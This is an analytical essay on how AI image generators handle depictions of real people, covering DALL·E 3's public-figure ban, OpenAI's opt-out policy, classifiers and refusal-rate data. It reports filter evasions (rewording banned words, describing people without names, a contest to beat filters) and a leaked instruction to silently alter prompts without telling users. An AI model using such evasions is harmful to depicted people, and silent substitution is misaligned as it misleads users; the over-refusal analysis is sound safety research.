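# How generative models should decide when depicting a real person is acceptable

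## The decision a model makes when asked to depict a real person

AI image and video generators produce pictures or footage from a written description, an uploaded photograph, or both. People use them to depict politicians, actors, dead relatives, colleagues and former partners, as well as invented characters. For each request, the system must either generate the depiction or decline, usually within seconds and without human review. At that point, acceptable and harmful requests often look much the same.

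Suppose one user asks for a cartoon of a president, another asks for a realistic photograph of the same president under arrest, and a third uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague and asks for an altered version. A filter that searches the text for famous names treats the first two requests identically, because both contain the president's name, and allows the third, because it contains no name. Most people would accept the cartoon, worry about the arrest photograph, and want to know more about the request involving the colleague.

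A good decision depends on whose likeness the image uses, what it shows them doing, how realistic it looks, whether they agreed to it, and what it is for. A likeness is a person's recognisable appearance or voice, however it was produced. A generator has decent evidence about the person, the act and the realism, because it processes the names, uploaded faces and finished image. It can only guess at consent, purpose and the eventual audience.

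### The five facts

A user can identify a person to a generator by name or by photograph. A name works only if the model learned that person's face in training, which in practice requires many captioned pictures online. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many, using 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model with openly available training data. Verma and colleagues counted how often each person appeared in the training images, generated 1,000 pictures of each, and scored the resemblance with face-comparison software. Resemblance stayed near zero for people who rarely appeared in the training images and jumped at between 234 and 527 images, depending on the model and the group. The figures come from older models, and the method assumes that every picture of a person contributes equally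 to what the model learns, which Verma and colleagues admit is not quite true. The pattern still explains why a model can depict a president from a name alone but usually cannot depict a user's colleague that way.

An uploaded photograph removes that limit because it supplies the face, so the system can alter a picture of anybody. But the upload doesn't identify the person. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult and photorealistic child, where "photorealistic" means able to pass for a photograph or camera footage. These categories don't identify the person either, and nothing in the picture reveals whether the uploader is the person shown or that person's friend or ex-partner.

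OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) set different rules for editing existing images and generating new ones from text prompts. It barred users from editing an image of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Public figures, meaning people widely known through office, fame or events, could opt out of being depicted from a text prompt by submitting a form.

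Names are also ambiguous. In the forum thread *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer reported asking Google's image model for a close-up of a "John Smith" with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The system blocked the picture, even at the loosest filter setting, with an error code that Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists under "Celebrity".

The act is easier to detect, since the prompt describes it and the finished image shows it. Checks for nudity, blood or hate symbols use this evidence. But some damaging acts look harmless. In January 2026 the White House posted a realistic altered photograph of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong after her arrest. Fortune (2026) reported that the Homeland Security Secretary's account had already posted the original, and that the White House version showed her crying. An image of a crying woman breaks no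 rule about violence or sex. This one was harmful because it gave a false impression of how a real person behaved, which nobody could detect without knowing what the original looked like.

The cartoon and the arrest photograph differ mostly in realism, which can make a picture of a president in handcuffs look like evidence instead of comment. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) reflect this by forbidding the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Even imperfect realism can confuse people. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to generate scores of pictures of a fictional arrest of Donald Trump. He labelled them as AI-generated, and some had flaws such as distorted faces and hands or Trump wearing a police utility belt. *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn't what you think* (Lajka and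 Marcelo, 2023) reports that an Instagram post presenting some of them as genuine still drew more than 79,000 likes.

Higgins told the two reporters that the pictures were a casual demonstration of how good and bad Midjourney was at real scenes. Whoever reposted them had some other aim. Even a generator with complete information about Higgins's purpose would have had no information about the audience the pictures eventually reached. Google Cloud acknowledges a more basic problem in its guidelines, which is that Imagen may lack the contextual understanding to produce images suited to every situation or audience.

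An image does not show whether the person in it consented to being depicted. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on Google's developer forum, Xerost described building a video service around an artist who had signed a licence covering AI-generated video. Google's filter rejected the artist's reference photograph before generation started. This is one developer's account, but it is what one would expect from a filter that matches faces and has no access to contracts.

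When a system cannot verify consent, the common substitute is to ask the user. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that users of Sora, the video product OpenAI closed in April 2026, had to attest that everyone in a photograph had consented before they uploaded it. This relies on the user's honesty, and a person who plans to humiliate a colleague has a reason to lie. OpenAI therefore set stricter limits on videos made from these photographs than on videos of people who had enrolled their own likeness in the app. That is sensible, because a system should allow an image to show less when the evidence of consent is weaker.

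### Where a provider can intervene

Developers can first limit depictions of real people when they choose the training data. OpenAI filters its data to reduce personal information and explicit material, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), and Verma and colleagues offer their threshold as a guide for developers who want to respect privacy. But filtering blocks acceptable depictions along with harmful ones, since a model that never learned a president's face can draw neither the cartoon nor the arrest photograph. It also doesn't protect the colleague, whose face the user uploads.

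When users reach an image generator through a chatbot, the chat model can refuse to call the image tool. It can see the whole conversation, which is the closest a system gets to evidence of the user's purpose, and it can explain its decision. It can also offer a safe alternative instead of refusing. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes how the company trained the "thinking" mode of its April 2026 image model to turn a violating request into a safe picture.

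A prompt check automatically reviews a request, including any uploaded images, before the model generates anything. The crudest version is a list of forbidden words. BuzzFeed News reported that Midjourney banned the word "arrested" after Higgins's pictures spread. The Decoder found that users could still describe the same scene in other words. Midjourney users objected that the word has plenty of legitimate uses, and one cancelled a $50-a-month subscription over the ban. Midjourney also blocked names inconsistently. It blocked "Xi Jinping", but The Decoder's testers easily made pictures of Putin, Trump, Merkel and Biden.

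Newer prompt checks use language models that process the whole request. OpenAI's September 2026 system analyses an uploaded image together with its instruction. Joint analysis is necessary in the case of the colleague's holiday photograph, because the photograph and an instruction to change an outfit are each harmless alone.

An output check reviews the finished image before the user sees it. Only this check can measure how real the image looks, and it can stop an image that breaks the rules even when the request seemed harmless. In OpenAI's April 2026 tests, checks on the request and the output each caught violating images that the other missed. Google also runs both checks, and Google Cloud publishes separate error codes for a celebrity detected in the prompt and one detected in the image.

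OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks help viewers who check an image after it leaves the system, but most viewers of a post do not check, and the marks do not prevent the depiction itself. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google's watermark detector initially flagged the Levy Armstrong picture, but the White House had already published it.

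Account enforcement can consider a pattern of requests over time, while every other check judges a single request or image. OpenAI's usage policies allow it to withdraw a user's access, and the user can appeal. Its September 2026 system card mentions suspensions only in connection with biological misuse, so it is unclear how often anyone loses an account for depicting a real person. Higgins said that Midjourney locked him out over the Trump pictures, even though they were labelled. Accounts can also carry permissions. Google Cloud's documentation for its video model Veo refers to an allowlist for projects that depict prominent people photorealistically, and a list like that is one way for a provider to recognise a signed licence.

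### Missed violations and over-refusals

Any of these checks can fail in two ways. It can miss a violation, letting an image that breaks the provider's policy reach the user, or it can over-refuse, rejecting a request that the policy allows. Both errors are defined relative to the provider's policy, so low error rates don't show that the policy itself is good. If a company bans every picture of a president, refusing to draw a cartoon of one counts as a correct decision, and the error rates don't include the loss to the cartoonist.

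Many automated checks score a request or an image for how likely it is to break the rules, and block whatever scores above a threshold. A check might give the arrest photograph 0.9, a satirical cartoon of the arrest 0.6, and a cruel but subtle alteration of the colleague's photograph 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would block only the arrest photograph and miss the alteration, while a threshold of 0.4 would block all three, including the cartoon. No threshold can block the alteration and allow the cartoon, because the check scored the cartoon higher.

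Google leaves part of this choice to its customers. Developers can pick a filter setting for Imagen, and Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* warns that the loosest one blocks fewer requests but may let more objectionable content through. OpenAI saw the same tradeoff in its 2025 tests, where turning on the chat model's refusals blocked a few more violating images but also more permitted requests.

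The pattern also holds across companies. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image systems on 1,800 harmless prompts that sound risky and on harmful counterparts written with the help of a language model. Systems that handled the harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The prompts are synthetic and cover subjects from self-harm to copyright, so the results reflect general caution more than the treatment of real people.

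Their results also show that refusing fewer harmless prompts doesn't have to mean allowing more harmful ones. DALL·E 3, accessed through OpenAI's API, refused fewer harmless prompts than Google's Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also did better on the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a text filter built on a language model. A filter that takes more of a request's meaning into account can reduce both kinds of error, whereas changing a threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

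The two errors also affect different people, since over-refusal harms the user and a missed violation usually harms the depicted person, who took no part in the exchange and may learn of the image only after others have seen it. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI and writes as reservoirsamples, argued that companies underrate the harm of refusing. Broad restrictions feel safe, and nobody counts the jokes, lessons and ideas they prevent because these never appear. Jang also acknowledged that with public figures it can be hard to separate news, satire and the interests of the person shown.

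The argument is persuasive for the cartoon of the president. It is much weaker for the colleague's photograph, because refusing an edit does the user little harm, while a missed violation can harm someone for years. Applying the same strictness to every request would therefore be a mistake. OpenAI made a similar trade-off when it tuned its photograph classifier to label borderline faces as children, accepting that it would misjudge some young-looking adults.

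### Four legal terms

Courts and legislatures use their own terms for these facts. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, Rosenberg's law review article about OpenAI's video model Sora 2, lists privacy, likeness and intellectual property among the areas of law that realistic generated video affects. Disputes over a depicted person depend mostly on four ideas.

The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. In the United States it comes mainly from state law, so its scope varies, and some states let heirs inherit it. Using an actor's face to sell phones without permission typically violates this right, but news coverage of the actor generally does not.

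Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to others, that damages someone's reputation. A picture can qualify if viewers take it for a record of something that happened, so the arrest photograph carries a legal risk that the cartoon mostly does not. American public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

A nonconsensual intimate image is a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person that someone made or shared without that person's permission. Many legal systems punish sharing these images, and a growing number treat generated ones like real photographs. Unlike defamation, this wrong does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real, so labeling it "AI-generated" does not make it acceptable.

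Parody imitates its target to mock or comment on it. American law protects it as free speech even when it is cruel. The Supreme Court held this in 1988, in a case about a magazine's mockery of the preacher Jerry Falwell. That protection is weakest where a reasonable viewer could take the parody for fact, and photorealistic generators make that mistake much easier.

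## DALL·E 3: blocking every public figure

In October 2023 OpenAI added its new image model, DALL·E 3, to ChatGPT and prohibited it from depicting public figures for any purpose. The rule barred a cartoon of the president as well as a fake photograph of the president under arrest. OpenAI dropped the rule in March 2025, but it is still the clearest example of a rule based on identity alone, and OpenAI published enough about it to show how well it worked.

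OpenAI first applied this rule to an earlier version of DALL·E. In *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, a post on its community forum, it announced that the system would reject requests for the likeness of any public figure, including celebrities, and not just prominent politicians as before. The system would also reject uploaded images containing realistic faces. With these two safeguards against deceptive images in place, OpenAI let users share photorealistic generated faces on social media.

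The first reply approved of the change and asked about Napoleon, Elvis, King Tut and the Mona Lisa. Another user objected that abuse depends on intent and context, and that pictures of people have many harmless uses. A third answered that a system that can do something dangerous, but is supposed to do it only in approved cases, can be tricked about which case it is in. That is a good argument for a blanket rule, since a generator can't verify a user's purpose.

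### How OpenAI enforced it

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of the model could reliably generate public figures. It describes filters that removed the most explicit sexual and violent material and some hate symbols from the training data, but none for famous faces. OpenAI put four safeguards around the model rather than trying to remove public figures from its parameters, a technique that matters more for models anyone can download.

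Users described a picture to ChatGPT, which wrote the prompt for DALL·E 3. ChatGPT could decline to write one, which stopped the request before it reached the image model.

The second safeguard was a name blocklist, which stops any request containing a name on a stored list. A blocklist takes little compute and is predictable, but it covers only the names somebody thought to add. OpenAI extended its list of public figures after the early trial.

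The third was prompt rewriting. ChatGPT already expanded short requests into detailed prompts because these produced better pictures, and OpenAI used the same step to remove names. In one test, a request for Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a prompt for "a political leader" doing the same. LeBron James became "a professional basketball player".

The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces what appear to be ChatGPT's standing instructions for rewriting image prompts. OpenAI has not confirmed the text, but ChatGPT returned the same wording to different accounts. Under these instructions, ChatGPT had to replace any reference to a specific person with a generic description that revealed only gender and physique. It had to do this without telling the user, even if the user had asked for the prompt to stay unchanged.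 The rule also covered misspelled names and people ChatGPT had never heard of. Titles had to become vaguer too, with "president" becoming "politician" and "Pope" becoming "religious figure". A name could stay only if it would appear in the picture as written text.

Another line in the same instructions told ChatGPT not to create images of politicians or other public figures and to suggest other ideas instead. One line called for a refusal and the other for quietly substituting someone else, which may be why some users got a refusal and others got a picture of a stranger.

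The last of the four safeguards, and the only one that examined faces, was a classifier that checked finished images for public figures and removed the images that contained them.

### What the tests found

OpenAI first gave an early version to a small group of users, who made more than 100,000 requests. About 3,500 of the resulting images contained public figures. OpenAI put the share at under 2.6%, which implies a total of roughly 135,000 images. In response, OpenAI added the ChatGPT refusals, the longer blocklist and the output check.

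OpenAI then ran two tests of 500 prompts each. For the first, GPT-4 wrote prompts that asked for public figures. A classifier picked out the resulting images that contained faces, GPT-4 identified the faces, and people reviewed its labels. The early version showed a public figure in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version in none. The early version's rate was probably low because it was already rewriting prompts. If each prompt produced one image, zero public figures in 500 images is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

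The second, harder test used 500 prompts from the trial that OpenAI had already found likely to produce public figures, and many of the prompts did not ask for one outright. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which includes the output check, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7%, or three or four prompts, still produced a public figure. The remaining 36.5%, roughly 180 prompts, produced images with no public figure.

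That 0.7% is a share of all the prompts, including those that produced no picture. Of the prompts that did produce one, about 1 in 53 led to a picture of a public figure. The test relied on GPT-4 to recognise faces, so it could have missed a regional politician whom GPT-4 did not know.

In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts, each asking for a photograph. They sent these to DALL·E 3 every week for 18 weeks, and OpenAI blocked 17% of the 7,200 requests. Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten prompts did, and in most of those J.D. Vance's surname was misread as a first name ("a man named Vance"). Rewriting removed Tim Walz's name from a prompt about him on the campaign trail and described him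 as an energetic "Caucasian male politician".

OpenAI blocked prompts inconsistently. The study paired each prompt with a reworded version that meant the same thing, and when OpenAI blocked one, it blocked the other only 25% of the time. For Stability AI, another image company in the study, the figure was 96%. One of the few prompts that any company blocked every week came from a Newsmax headline and asked DALL·E 3 to show Kamala Harris staging a coup against Joe Biden. Greene and colleagues suspect that DALL·E 3's rewriting of prompts caused the inconsistency, since the filters may have seen a different text each time.

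They still conclude that rewriting "effectively limited the model's utility for generating political deepfakes". That is probably right, but they checked the text of the prompts and did not look for politicians' faces in the images, which can show a famous person even when the prompt names no one.

### Why a name is a poor handle on identity

In OpenAI's own trial, the early version sometimes drew a recognisable star when a user asked only for "a famous pop-star". The system card gives the rewritten Kim and James prompts as examples of the same fault, since the early version could still draw the person after the rewriting had removed the name. OpenAI's outside testers also produced images of known public figures by hinting at them without naming anyone.

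A caption that names a politician often also mentions the office, clothes or setting, so the model learns to associate the face with those words too. Removing the name weakens this association but doesn't eliminate it.

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested whether image models can draw 50 fictional characters, such as Batman and Elsa, without being given their names. Playground v2.5, an openly available model, produced about 60% of the characters from prompts with their names and about 48% from descriptions of around 60 words without them. DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman but drew both from descriptions. Real people are probably harder to generate from descriptions, because their clothes identify them far less precisely than a character's costume does.

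He and colleagues also imitated OpenAI's rewriting step and found it insufficient on its own. It worked better with a negative prompt, a list of features for the model to avoid. A provider could instead block the descriptive words, but those words also appear in many innocent requests. Midjourney had the same problem when it banned "arrested".

Filtering by name also catches requests it shouldn't. Many people share a name with someone famous, and an instruction to replace even unknown names would catch a user's invented character or late grandfather.

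The output check avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the wording. But it presumably needs its own list of famous faces, which somebody has to draw up. It also has to work in every product that uses the model. In January 2024 sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on social media, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* linked them to Microsoft Designer, a free tool that, as VentureBeat noted, ran on DALL·E 3. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) reports that the research company Graphika traced them to an online contest to defeat the filters on such services. Microsoft then tightened Designer's safeguards.

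### What the rule cost

OpenAI's examples of the early version drawing public figures when it should not have include Kim Jong-un with a ukulele, LeBron James as a jockey in a digital painting and Nelson Mandela in a superhero's suit. Hardly anyone would mistake these pictures for news, but the rule blocked them along with the fake arrest photograph. It also blocked the biographer's portrait, the history teacher's illustration and the cartoonist's joke. Mandela died in 2013, so the rule covered at least one dead person, which is a strict answer to the question about Napoleon and Elvis.

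Nobody knows how many harmless requests the rule stopped. OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before the American election ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz. OpenAI offered the figure as evidence that it was preventing deepfakes, but it did not break the requests down by purpose. They surely included both attempts to deceive people and harmless requests, such as pictures for a birthday card.

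Replacing a public figure with a generic person can mislead viewers in a way that refusing the request does not. GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI* describes asking DALL·E for pictures of named leaders and getting generic politicians, often with no warning. DALL·E depicted Barack and Michelle Obama as white. A reader who does not know what a foreign leader looks like could mistake such a picture for a real likeness, and so could an automated publishing system. The warnings were absent one day, present the next and gone again the day after.

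Replacing a public figure's name with a description works poorly however much detail the description keeps. If it keeps a lot, the famous face may return. Mandela's name, for example, became "a well-respected elderly black politician", which still suggests only a few people. If it keeps little, the user gets a picture of somebody else presented as the leader. A plain refusal is more honest because the user learns that the system has not done what they asked.

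The rule also did not prevent harms that don't involve a famous person. OpenAI's testers made realistic pictures of invented events, including political ones, and fake security footage or a picture of an anonymous crowd can mislead people as effectively as a president's face.

Private people were on no list, and no company could compile one that included everybody's colleagues and former partners. This mattered less in 2023 because DALL·E 3 worked from text, and a model rarely learns a private person's face. Those limits, rather than the rule against depicting public figures, protected private people until March 2025, when ChatGPT's new image generator began accepting photographs and altering them.

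OpenAI changed the rule at the same time, allowing images of adult public figures unless they opted out. It called the new approach "more fine-grained" than DALL·E's and said it made room for educational, historical, satirical and political uses. In the reservoirsamples post, Joanne Jang wrote that OpenAI also made the change because it did not want to decide who is "important enough" to be on a list. Any company that keeps a blocklist of public figures has to make that decision, and a mayor, a viral teenager and the victim of a notorious crime are all hard cases.

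After OpenAI dropped these safeguards, ChatGPT drew about half of the fifteen well-known people it was asked to place at a protest, in a test reported by Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). By OpenAI's own numbers, the safeguards had mostly worked, but it gave them up because of the images they kept people from making.

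## ChatGPT images: allowing public figures unless they opt out

In March 2025 OpenAI built a new ChatGPT image generator into GPT-4o, the model already used for the chat itself. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that, without controls, the generator could alter photographs in ways that harmed the people in them. The card also set out the rule that replaced the ban on public figures.

Under the new rule, OpenAI extended its safeguards for editing realistic photographs of people to public figures. These safeguards restrict what a picture shows, such as erotic content, hateful imagery, some kinds of violence and instructions for crimes. They allow a cartoon of the president at a desk but block an erotic picture of the president, as they would one of a colleague. OpenAI also said it would try to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18, which left room for drawings of them.

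The rule was less clear about the fake arrest photograph. A picture of a president in handcuffs is neither erotic nor hateful, and it need not be violent. OpenAI's list of restricted content ended with "other areas", which may have included false pictures of events, but the passage on public figures did not mention such pictures. A year later, in the April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI warned that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political images of real people and events. It stated explicitly that such images violate its usage policies.

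OpenAI was more cautious about artists' work than about faces. The 2025 generator refused requests to imitate the style of a living artist, but it allowed images of a well-known illustrator's face unless the illustrator opted out.

### Who decides whose face is off limits

In the reservoirsamples post during launch week, Joanne Jang defended the change. Jang wanted the policy to apply equally to everyone, without OpenAI judging who was "important enough" for a blocklist. Instead, OpenAI would keep an opt-out list that "anyone who can be depicted by our models" could join.

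This is a good argument against a list that OpenAI writes, but it doesn't settle what should happen to people who have neither opted out nor given permission. OpenAI could also have avoided ranking people by refusing to depict any real person without permission, and later in 2025 it chose roughly that rule for video. The case for the permissive default has to rest on Jang's other argument, that refusals prevent jokes, lessons and ideas, and that nobody counts these losses. That argument is convincing for a president, since few politicians would give permission to a cartoonist who mocks them, but much weaker for a teenager who went viral last month.

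The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that competition and politics also influenced the change. Competitors such as xAI had put very few restrictions on their image tools, and American politics had turned against content moderation. Jang expected people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards and rejected the charge. Both accounts could be true, and a commercial motive would not weaken the argument about lists.

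OpenAI described the opt-out in only a few sentences. Neither the system card nor Jang's post explained how to join the list or how OpenAI would confirm that a request came from the right person. The form on OpenAI's policy page covers only images that users generate from text, while edits to uploaded images need the depicted person's explicit consent. OpenAI did not mention the opt-out in its April and September 2026 system cards, and none of the three cards gives the number of people on the list.

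The opt-out list protects only people who use it. They have to know that the model can draw them, learn that the list exists, find the form, and repeat this at every other company with a similar rule. Senators and film stars have staff to do this. But a model can learn a face from a few hundred captioned pictures, so it can also draw regional politicians, minor athletes and people who became known through a crime or a scandal. Most of them have nobody reading AI companies' policies for them, and many would hear of the list only after seeing a picture they hated. The dead can't opt out, and OpenAI did not explain in the card whether relatives could do it for them.

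The opt-out list may also protect some people too much. OpenAI wrote that public figures can opt out of being depicted, and it did not distinguish cartoons from realistic pictures. If the opt-out works that way, a head of government could fill in the form and have the whole DALL·E 3 rule apply to them again, which would block satire as well as forgery. To enforce the opt-out, OpenAI would need to recognise the person by name, face or both, with the same weaknesses as its old blocklist.

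A reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. A list of names would do nothing for most private people, because the model can't draw them from a name. To stop edits to a colleague's holiday photograph, OpenAI would have to recognise the colleague's face in every upload. That would require a database of private people's faces, which might be worse than the edits. The alternative is a rule that users must have the person's consent, which the system can't check.

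OpenAI's written rules for users are stricter than the limits it described for the generator. Its usage policies ban likenesses that could confuse people about what is authentic, which would cover the arrest photograph but not the cartoon. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* summarises the policies more broadly, as a ban on using another person's likeness without permission. Taken literally, that would rule out the cartoon too, so the narrower wording fits the opt-out rule better. OpenAI cites the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, for its general aim of giving users as much creative freedom as possible while minimising harm.

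### The price of extra refusals

OpenAI published both kinds of error for its 2025 image generator, which providers rarely do. It built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers tried to get around the safeguards. It ran the test with only the prompt and output checks on, then with the chat model also able to refuse. The not_unsafe score measures how often the system avoided producing a violating image, and not_overrefuse measures how often it avoided refusing a permitted request. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the error rate, so a not_unsafe score of 0.955 means 45 missed violations per 1,000 requests.

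The scores in the table are converted this way, on the assumption that OpenAI calculated missed violations as a share of requests that break its policy and over-refusals as a share of requests that don't.

| Test | Missed violations per 1,000: checks only | With chat refusals | Over-refusals per 1,000: checks only | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers, all topics | 45 | 29 | 59 | 144 |
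| Machine-written conversations, all topics | 31 | 25 | 101 | 170 |
| Text prompts modelled on real use | 71 | 68 | 4 | 7 |
| Outside testers, violent, abusive or hateful images | 86 | 48 | 83 | 205 |
| Machine-written, violent, abusive or hateful images | 41 | 32 | 111 | 179 |
| Outside testers, erotic images | 29 | 21 | 88 | 116 |

On the outside testers' requests, the chat model's refusals prevented 16 violating images per 1,000 violating requests and added 85 wrongful refusals per 1,000 permitted ones. If the test contained equal numbers of both, that is about five wrongful refusals for each violation prevented. On the machine-written conversations, the ratio was more than eleven to one. OpenAI had just argued against refusing too much, but it still made chat refusals its first line of defence, accepting more wrongful refusals in return for fewer violations.

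The tradeoff was better for violent, abusive or hateful images, with about three wrongful refusals for each violation prevented. Missed violations nearly halved, but the share of permitted requests that were refused rose from one in twelve to one in five. Making three users reword a battle scene is a small burden if it stops a realistic picture of a colleague being beaten, but it is harder to justify if it only stops a gory picture of a fictional monster. OpenAI put harassment, self-harm, extremist propaganda and graphic violence into a single category, so readers can't tell from these figures what the tradeoff was for pictures of real people.

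The rate in the table depends on an assumption about denominators that the card does not confirm. If OpenAI instead divided the violating images by all the conversations, and half of those conversations contained only permitted requests, then 45 per 1,000 overall would mean 90 per 1,000 violating requests, twice the rate in the table. OpenAI did not publish the share of conversations that contained only permitted requests.

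The scores may not be simple pass rates either. For instructions for illicit activities, OpenAI reports a not_unsafe score of 0.999 on 25 examples from the outside testers. Twenty-five pass-or-fail results could give a score of 0.96 or 1, but nothing in between. OpenAI must have run each example many times or averaged marks given on a scale, and it doesn't explain which. An automated grader did the marking, so the scores include its mistakes.

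Surprisingly, the missed-violation rate was higher on prompts modelled on real use than on requests from people trying to break the system, and chat refusals hardly reduced it. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Perhaps the testers' requests were more blatant, and borderline requests from ordinary users are harder to catch. Over-refusals were far rarer on the prompts modelled on real use, at 7 per 1,000, presumably because ordinary permitted requests are less borderline than the ones testers invent.

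On those prompts the chat refusals seem to do as much harm as good, with three fewer missed violations per 1,000 and three more over-refusals per 1,000. But in practice most requests are harmless. If 1% of a million requests broke the policy, the refusals would prevent 30 of the 710 violating images that would otherwise get through, and would wrongly turn away about 2,970 more permitted requests. The 1% is invented, but any realistic figure would produce a similar imbalance. To judge an extra safeguard, a provider therefore needs to know how common violating requests are and how much harm each one does, as well as the two rates.

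### Children in uploaded photographs

OpenAI accepted far more wrongful refusals where children were involved. Jang wrote that the company chose to "play it safe" whenever a decision involved younger users. At launch, ChatGPT would not edit a photograph of a child, even for the child's parents, although it could generate a realistic picture of an invented child within the usual content limits.

To enforce this, OpenAI adapted a classifier that it already used for Sora to detect people under 18. The new version labels an uploaded photograph as containing no photorealistic person, an adult or a child. If an adult and a child appear together, the correct label is "child", so ChatGPT would refuse to edit a family photograph even if the user wanted to change only the father's tie.

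OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images, about half of which showed photorealistic people. It correctly labeled about 1,080 of the 1,113 images of children (a recall of 0.97), but only about 713 of the 919 images of adults (a recall of 0.776).

Almost all of those adults must have ended up in the child group. The classifier recognised 99% of the realistic people as people of some age, so it put only about 20 of the 2,033 into the "no person" group. Even if all 20 were adults, it classified about 185 other adults as children, or a fifth of the adults in the test.

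OpenAI intended this and tuned the classifier to label borderline faces as children. An adult with a young face therefore can't edit their own picture. Mistaking a child for an adult exposes the child's photograph to editing under the looser adult rules, though the separate checks for sexual content involving minors still apply. The tuning is easy to defend because mistaking an adult for a child only denies someone a picture.

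When the classifier labeled someone a child, it was right 80% of the time (a precision of 0.80). Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the test set contained more children than adults, while most uploads to ChatGPT probably don't show children. If children appeared in one in ten photographs of people, and the classifier mislabeled adults as often as it did in the test, about two-thirds of its "child" labels would be wrong.

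OpenAI used other tools to detect sexual images of children. It compared every upload with known abuse images through Safer, a product of the child-protection organisation Thorn, and ran a classifier to find new abuse images. It banned the accounts behind confirmed matches and reported them to the American clearing house for such cases. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own classifier for such images, with guidance on fitting it into a wider child-safety system.

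### What the 2026 figures measure

By 2026 OpenAI had changed its tests. For Images 2.0 it wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce violating images, generated an image for each and had an automated grader judge each image ten times. The grader's consensus was that 685 images, or 22%, broke the policy. OpenAI's image check would have stopped 598 of these and its prompt check 529. Together they would have stopped 658 and missed 27.

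Those 27 images are 3.9% of the violating images but 0.9% of the prompts, and OpenAI calculated its figure of 99.1% safe outputs from the number of prompts. The 3.9% figure measures how well the checks work, while the 0.9% figure also depends on how often the model produces violating images.

Two checks help most when they fail on different images. If the prompt check's failures had been unrelated to the image check's, about 20 images would have escaped both. The actual number was 27, only a little higher, so the checks mostly made up for each other's mistakes. However, the grader and the image check are both AI models that reason about OpenAI's policies, and the test counts an image as safe if neither recognises it as a violation.

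In the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, 0.8% of the prompts led to a missed violation, nearly the same as in the standard mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking mode to turn a violating request into a safe picture, and only 6.7% of its images broke the policy. To collect enough violations to study, OpenAI had to run the prompts more than once, for 6,944 images in all. The checks missed 58 of the 464 violations, or 12.5%, against 3.9% in the standard mode, probably because the training had removed the obvious violations and left the subtle ones.

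In September 2026 OpenAI released two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, and compared them with Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that ended in a missed violation, overall and in the categories most likely to involve real people.

| Category | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
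| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

The figure for Images 2.0 is almost double the 0.9% from April, probably because the test became harder or the grading stricter rather than because the product got worse. Missed-violation rates from different cards can't be compared. The 2025 scores are even less comparable, because OpenAI says it has moved from matching images against categories of content to judging how harmful an output is.

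Sunburst appears to miss a third fewer violations than Images 2.0, but OpenAI reports that none of the differences in missed violations was statistically significant. It used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts using only those where their results differ. OpenAI published percentages without the number of prompts, but the counts behind them are probably small. In the political category, the smallest set that fits the percentages has 282 prompts, with three missed violations for Images 2.0, two for Flare and one for Sunburst, and a difference of two images could easily be luck.

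Both new versions answered significantly more of the adversarial prompts with a safe image, and the checks had significantly fewer images to block. OpenAI can therefore show that the model itself behaves better on these prompts, but not that fewer violations reach users.

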